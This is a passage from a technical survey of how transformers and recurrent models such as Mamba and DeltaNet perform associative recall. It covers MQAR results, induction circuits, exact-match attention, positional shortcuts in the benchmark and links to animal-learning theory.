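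|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| With attention at tokens that occurred before | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Adding attention only at repeated tokens brought the convolutional model almost level with the full attention model. The random control is hard to interpret at this size because it did worse than no attention. In smaller models, the control lowered perplexity from 12.90 to 12.13, while attention at repeated tokens lowered it to 11.06. Applying attention at every token also lowered perplexity on the other tokens from 10.50 to 8.91 (last row), so recall of repeated tokens is only part of what attention contributes.

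### Recurrent models catch up

These comparisons date from 2023, and some of the gap came from how researchers trained the rival models. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs, in which attention solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba, a recurrent model that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state, succeeded only within a very narrow range, which a coarse search can miss. With a well-chosen learning rate, it solved sequences much longer than its vectors are wide. Hyena also improved but remained well behind attention at small widths.

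Another recurrent model, DeltaNet, was about as easy to train as a transformer. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports narrowing the gap further with a fixed-size memory that switches between several linear maps.

A fixed-size state can still hold only a limited number of pairs. MQAR experiments have often used no more than 64 or 256. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) raised the number to 4,096, and Gated DeltaNet, a more recent version of DeltaNet, failed once there were too many pairs for its state. Softmax transformers of the same small size recalled nearly all the pairs because their store of keys and values grows with the text.

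### Why one layer of attention fails

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer reached only 2% accuracy on MQAR, and widening its vectors up to 2,048 entries didn't help. The model recalled about one pair per sequence on average, however many the sequence contained. They suggest that a single layer has too little memory, but guessing would produce the same score, because a model that picks one of the n values at random for each of n queries gets one right on average.

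A single-layer transformer lacks the key it needs for this lookup. In "A 4 B 3", the key at the position of "4" has to contain A for the query A to retrieve "4". In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer has to put A there, as in the induction circuit. A single layer can match the query A to the earlier A, but that retrieves only A, not "4".

A short convolution solves the problem by mixing neighbouring tokens before the head forms its queries, keys and values. With it, the one-layer transformer reached 99%. Applying the convolution to the keys alone worked just as well. This fits the explanation and agrees with Olsson and colleagues' experiment, in which each key included part of the previous key.

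A convolution on the values alone also worked, which is harder to explain. If the query matches the earlier A, the value there would have to contain the next token, but a convolution over only current and earlier tokens can't put it there. The model may be using another solution, perhaps storing each pair in a single value and separating the two tokens in the feed-forward layer.

Okpekpe and Orvieto also saw the one-layer transformer's loss change suddenly, without any gain in accuracy. They interpret this as an attempt to form an induction head, but the model might instead have learned to predict only values that appear in the text. With 16 pairs, spreading its prediction evenly over those values would lower the loss from 9.0 nats (for 8,192 equally likely tokens) to 2.8, but its answer would still be wrong 15 times out of 16.

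One-layer Mamba doesn't have this limitation, because it updates its state token by token and can take A into account when it reads 4. It scored 99%, and 98% without its short convolution. Transformers need a second layer to build keys, while recurrent models mainly need a larger state. On a task of copying a whole string, a Mamba with 150 million parameters scored 16% with 24 narrow layers and 100% with 12 wider ones.

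### When the key is already there

Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, study a task in which no earlier layer has to build the key. The text mixes tokens from several documents, and each token's vector has two parts, a tag v for its document and content z. The query contains one document's tag and no content. The model must find that document's tokens and predict something about the document, such as its sentiment.

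Suppose there are ten documents of equal length with orthogonal tags, and the matching tag scores 5 above the others. The head puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of its weight on the right document. Making every document ten times as long doesn't change this share, because the numbers of matching and competing tokens grow by the same factor. In MQAR, adding pairs increases only the number of competing tokens.

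The tag task also shows that a head can retrieve by content while spreading its attention over many tokens. With 1,000 tokens per document, it would take 955 tokens to account for 90% of this head's attention weight. Ramsauer and colleagues' fractions would place it in class III, even though it selects the right document.

Kawata and Suzuki prove that a shallow transformer can learn this kind of task from n examples with an error of at most

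$$\exp\!\big(-\Theta\big((\log n)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\big)\big)$$

where a larger α means that the documents' content distributions are smoother. They also prove that no method can improve on the exponent's rate of growth. The guarantee applies to the model that fits the examples best, and it assumes well-separated tags and no more documents than the tag has entries. It doesn't promise that gradient descent will find that model.

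### Finding the solution in training

Brösamle found that small transformers can fail to learn a recall task they have the capacity to solve. The models had two layers with one 64-entry head each. Each sequence listed key-value pairs, then repeated the keys in random order without their values. When the softmax transformers were trained directly on four pairs, none of three runs solved the task within 100,000 steps. They succeeded when Brösamle started with two pairs and repeatedly doubled the number, beginning each stage with the weights from the one before. The same architecture then handled 4,096 pairs almost perfectly.

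The task's design may partly explain the difficulty. In the letter-pair task of Bietti and colleagues, simply averaging over the whole text was enough to favour the right answer. In Brösamle's task, every value in the list occurs as a partner exactly once, so a uniform average favours none of them. Two-layer transformers in the other MQAR studies learned without this curriculum, so the difficulty isn't universal.

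The paper mainly studies a new kind of head that works like a dictionary. It converts each query and key into a string of plus and minus ones, reads the latest earlier position whose key matches the query exactly, and writes zero if none matches. It therefore needs no attention sink. Training uses a softer version that gradually becomes exact. After training on only eight pairs, these models recalled between 99.58% and 99.73% of 4,096 pairs. With a different learning-rate schedule, one of the three runs recalled only 0.05%, so a failed run is weak evidence of what such a head can do.

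### What the trained heads do

Brösamle found an induction circuit in both kinds of model. The dictionary heads make it possible to check the lookup directly. In the three runs, the second head read the right position for 99.77%, 99.56% and 99.44% of queries, almost exactly matching each run's accuracy on the same sequences.

The softmax heads were less precise, although their answers were nearly perfect too. These are their average attention weights with 4,096 pairs:

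| Run | First head, on the preceding key | Second head, on the right value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At a typical query, the second head can read about 10,000 tokens. If all the other tokens had equal scores, giving one token a weight of 0.69 would require a score gap of about 10, and a weight of 0.93 would require a gap of nearly 12. These tiny models learned gaps much wider than the average spread of 5.69 in Gemma 2B, so a 64-entry head can search thousands of tokens if the task requires it.

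If the head with 0.69 of its weight on the right token spreads the rest evenly, it is in class I by the 90% count. It still supplies the right answer, because no competing value gets more than a tiny share and the model only has to rank the right value first, which doesn't require a clean copy of it.

### One key, several values

If a key occurs with several values, the correct answer depends on the kind of memory. A dictionary that overwrites old entries returns the latest value. A softmax over identical keys weights their values equally, so a Hopfield update would return the average. Neither would draw on values that never occurred with the key.

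Brösamle tested this with 64 keys, each paired with four different values in random order. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the four values and to all other tokens. For comparison, the first two rows show results for ideal memories.

| Memory | First value | Second | Third | Latest | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary that overwrites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
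| Even average over matches | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exact-match transformer | 0 | 0 | less than 0.01 | over 0.99 | less than 0.01 |
| Softmax transformer | less than 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The exact-match transformer is almost a perfect dictionary, as its rule requires. The softmax transformer gives more probability to recent values, presumably because its scores also depend on position. No model was trained on repeated keys, so spreading probability over the four values isn't an error in itself. But the softmax transformer also gives 26% of its probability to tokens that never occurred with the key, which neither ideal memory would do. Its near-perfect score on ordinary MQAR doesn't reveal this weakness, because each key there has only one value.

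### Shortcuts in the standard test

The standard form of MQAR puts all the pairs at the beginning, so a model can learn to look only there. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba with the pairs in one arrangement and tested it with others:

| Pairs during training | Tested at the start | Tested at the end | Tested scattered |
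|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.72% | 15.44% | 22.37% |
| At the end | 82.64% | 99.35% | 54.08% |
| Scattered | 90.80% | 78.09% | 80.98% |

So a model with a nearly perfect score on the standard test failed most questions when the pairs appeared elsewhere in the input. A reconstruction of how much Mamba used each token showed that it still concentrated on the start of the input. Mamba also relied on position when the same key occurred four times with different values. A model trained with pairs at the start mostly returned a value from the first quarter, while a model trained with pairs at the end returned a value from the later parts.

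Even with the shortcut, the model learned a form of lookup, though one restricted to the start of the text, where all the pairs were. It couldn't have scored 99.72% without using the key to choose between them.

You and colleagues also varied the length of the keys and values. After training on one-token values, Mamba scored zero on two-token values, though this may only mean that it had never learned to continue an answer. A model trained on one-token keys and two-token values scored 99.90% when tested with two-token keys. It could do this by matching only one token of each key, since random keys rarely share a token. When the team made the last token of every key identical, a model trained on two-token keys stayed above 90% with four pairs but declined sharply with more.

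These experiments show that a score on the standard test can't rule out shortcuts, but they concern Mamba, so softmax heads may not take the same ones. Scattering the pairs and giving different keys a shared token would be a fairer test for any architecture.

### Predictions from animal learning

Calling attention a memory is more useful if it predicts something that might turn out to be wrong. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, takes such predictions from research on how animals learn that one event signals another. They concern linear attention, which keeps its pairs in a matrix S. Ordinary linear attention adds every new pair in full, while DeltaNet adds only what the memory got wrong:

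$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta\,k_t^{\top}(v_t-k_tS_{t-1})$$

The DeltaNet rule is the same as the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which explains an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and then the light and a tone together precede food, the animal learns little about the tone, because the light already predicted the food.

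If β = 0.5 and the light and tone have orthogonal keys, the light's strength is 0.875 after three pairings with food. When the light and tone then appear together, the error is 0.125 and the tone gains 0.0625. Without the earlier training, the error would be 1 and the tone would gain 0.5, so blocking reduces the tone's gain by 87.5%. Under the additive rule, the tone gains the same amount with or without the earlier training.

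This much follows from the equations. Qiao separates such results from measurements on trained models, which could have come out differently. In one-layer models trained on general recall and never on blocking, the blocking effect was 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.002 for additive linear attention, where 1 would mean complete blocking. The prediction held, but DeltaNet's effect was less than a tenth of the 0.942 in a simulation of the bare update rule. The effect also depends on how the cues are encoded. When they were dense random vectors, no architecture showed blocking on this measure.

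Another test concerned forgetting. An animal's extinguished response often returns after a delay, which suggests that the old memory survives. Qiao proves that a single linear memory can't show this recovery if later keys are orthogonal to the old one. Trained networks with several layers might still show it, and a two-layer DeltaNet at first seemed to, as its response rose by 8.11% of the original. Correcting for a general bias towards the trained outcome and for untrained position signals reduced the rise to 0.29%.

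Another theory of animal learning suggests that a memory should learn faster about cues whose outcomes have been unpredictable. Qiao built this into DeltaNet and tested it on a task with both reliable and unreliable cues, where it should have helped. But accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 75.9% for ordinary DeltaNet, and training had left the new mechanism almost switched off.

MQAR only requires a model to pick the right value from the stored ones, which is much easier than returning that value accurately. In Qiao's analysis of capacity, if a linear memory stores n pairs with random keys of d entries, the expected squared error in a returned value of length 1 is (n − 1)/d. With 64 pairs and 64 entries, the error is about as large as the value itself. In simulations of the additive rule, the number of pairs the memory could return accurately grew roughly as d to the power 1.22, while the number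 it could identify grew as d to the power 1.89.

Softmax attention has no exact counterpart among these learning rules, so the predictions don't carry over to the heads of BERT, GPT-2 or Llama. In one blocking test, a trained softmax model showed almost no effect (0.014).

### From the task to language models

Success on MQAR shows that an architecture can do lookup and that training can find it. A language model trains for a different goal, and performance on the two can differ considerably. Brösamle trained the same three architectures on web text:

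| Architecture | Recall of thousands of pairs in tiny models | Parameters of language model | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | nearly perfect, after a curriculum | 834 million | 2.506 |
| Gated DeltaNet | fails | 892 million | 2.492 |
| Exact-match transformer | nearly perfect | 834 million | 2.657 |

Gated DeltaNet failed the recall task but had the lowest loss, and the exact-match transformer, which passed, had the highest. Most next-token predictions evidently don't depend on storing thousands of arbitrary pairs.

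Brösamle measured whether models use earlier text for recall by replacing the earlier occurrences of a rare token pair with random tokens and comparing the loss on its later occurrence. When the occurrences were 8,000 to 16,000 tokens apart, keeping the original text lowered the loss by 2.1 nats for the exact-match transformer and 0.7 for Gated DeltaNet. The softmax transformer also recalled well at long distances.

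This test counted only cases in which the first token of the pair hadn't appeared with a different continuation in between. The recall tokens of Arora and colleagues include cases in which it had. By Brösamle's count, these make up 16% at distances below 128 tokens and 72% at the longest distances. A model that remembers the pair perfectly can still choose the wrong continuation in these cases, so the older measure combines memory with the ability to choose between several remembered continuations.

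The exact-match language model, whose heads can only look up a single earlier position, needed almost twice as many parameters as a softmax transformer to reach the same loss. The gap might mean that ordinary heads benefit from averaging over several tokens, but Brösamle attributes at least part of it to the training method. Of the model's 576 heads, 56 never found a matching key, and most of the others usually read nearby tokens. A head can read nearby tokens without using content, because if it gives every token the same key, its latest match is always at the previous position.
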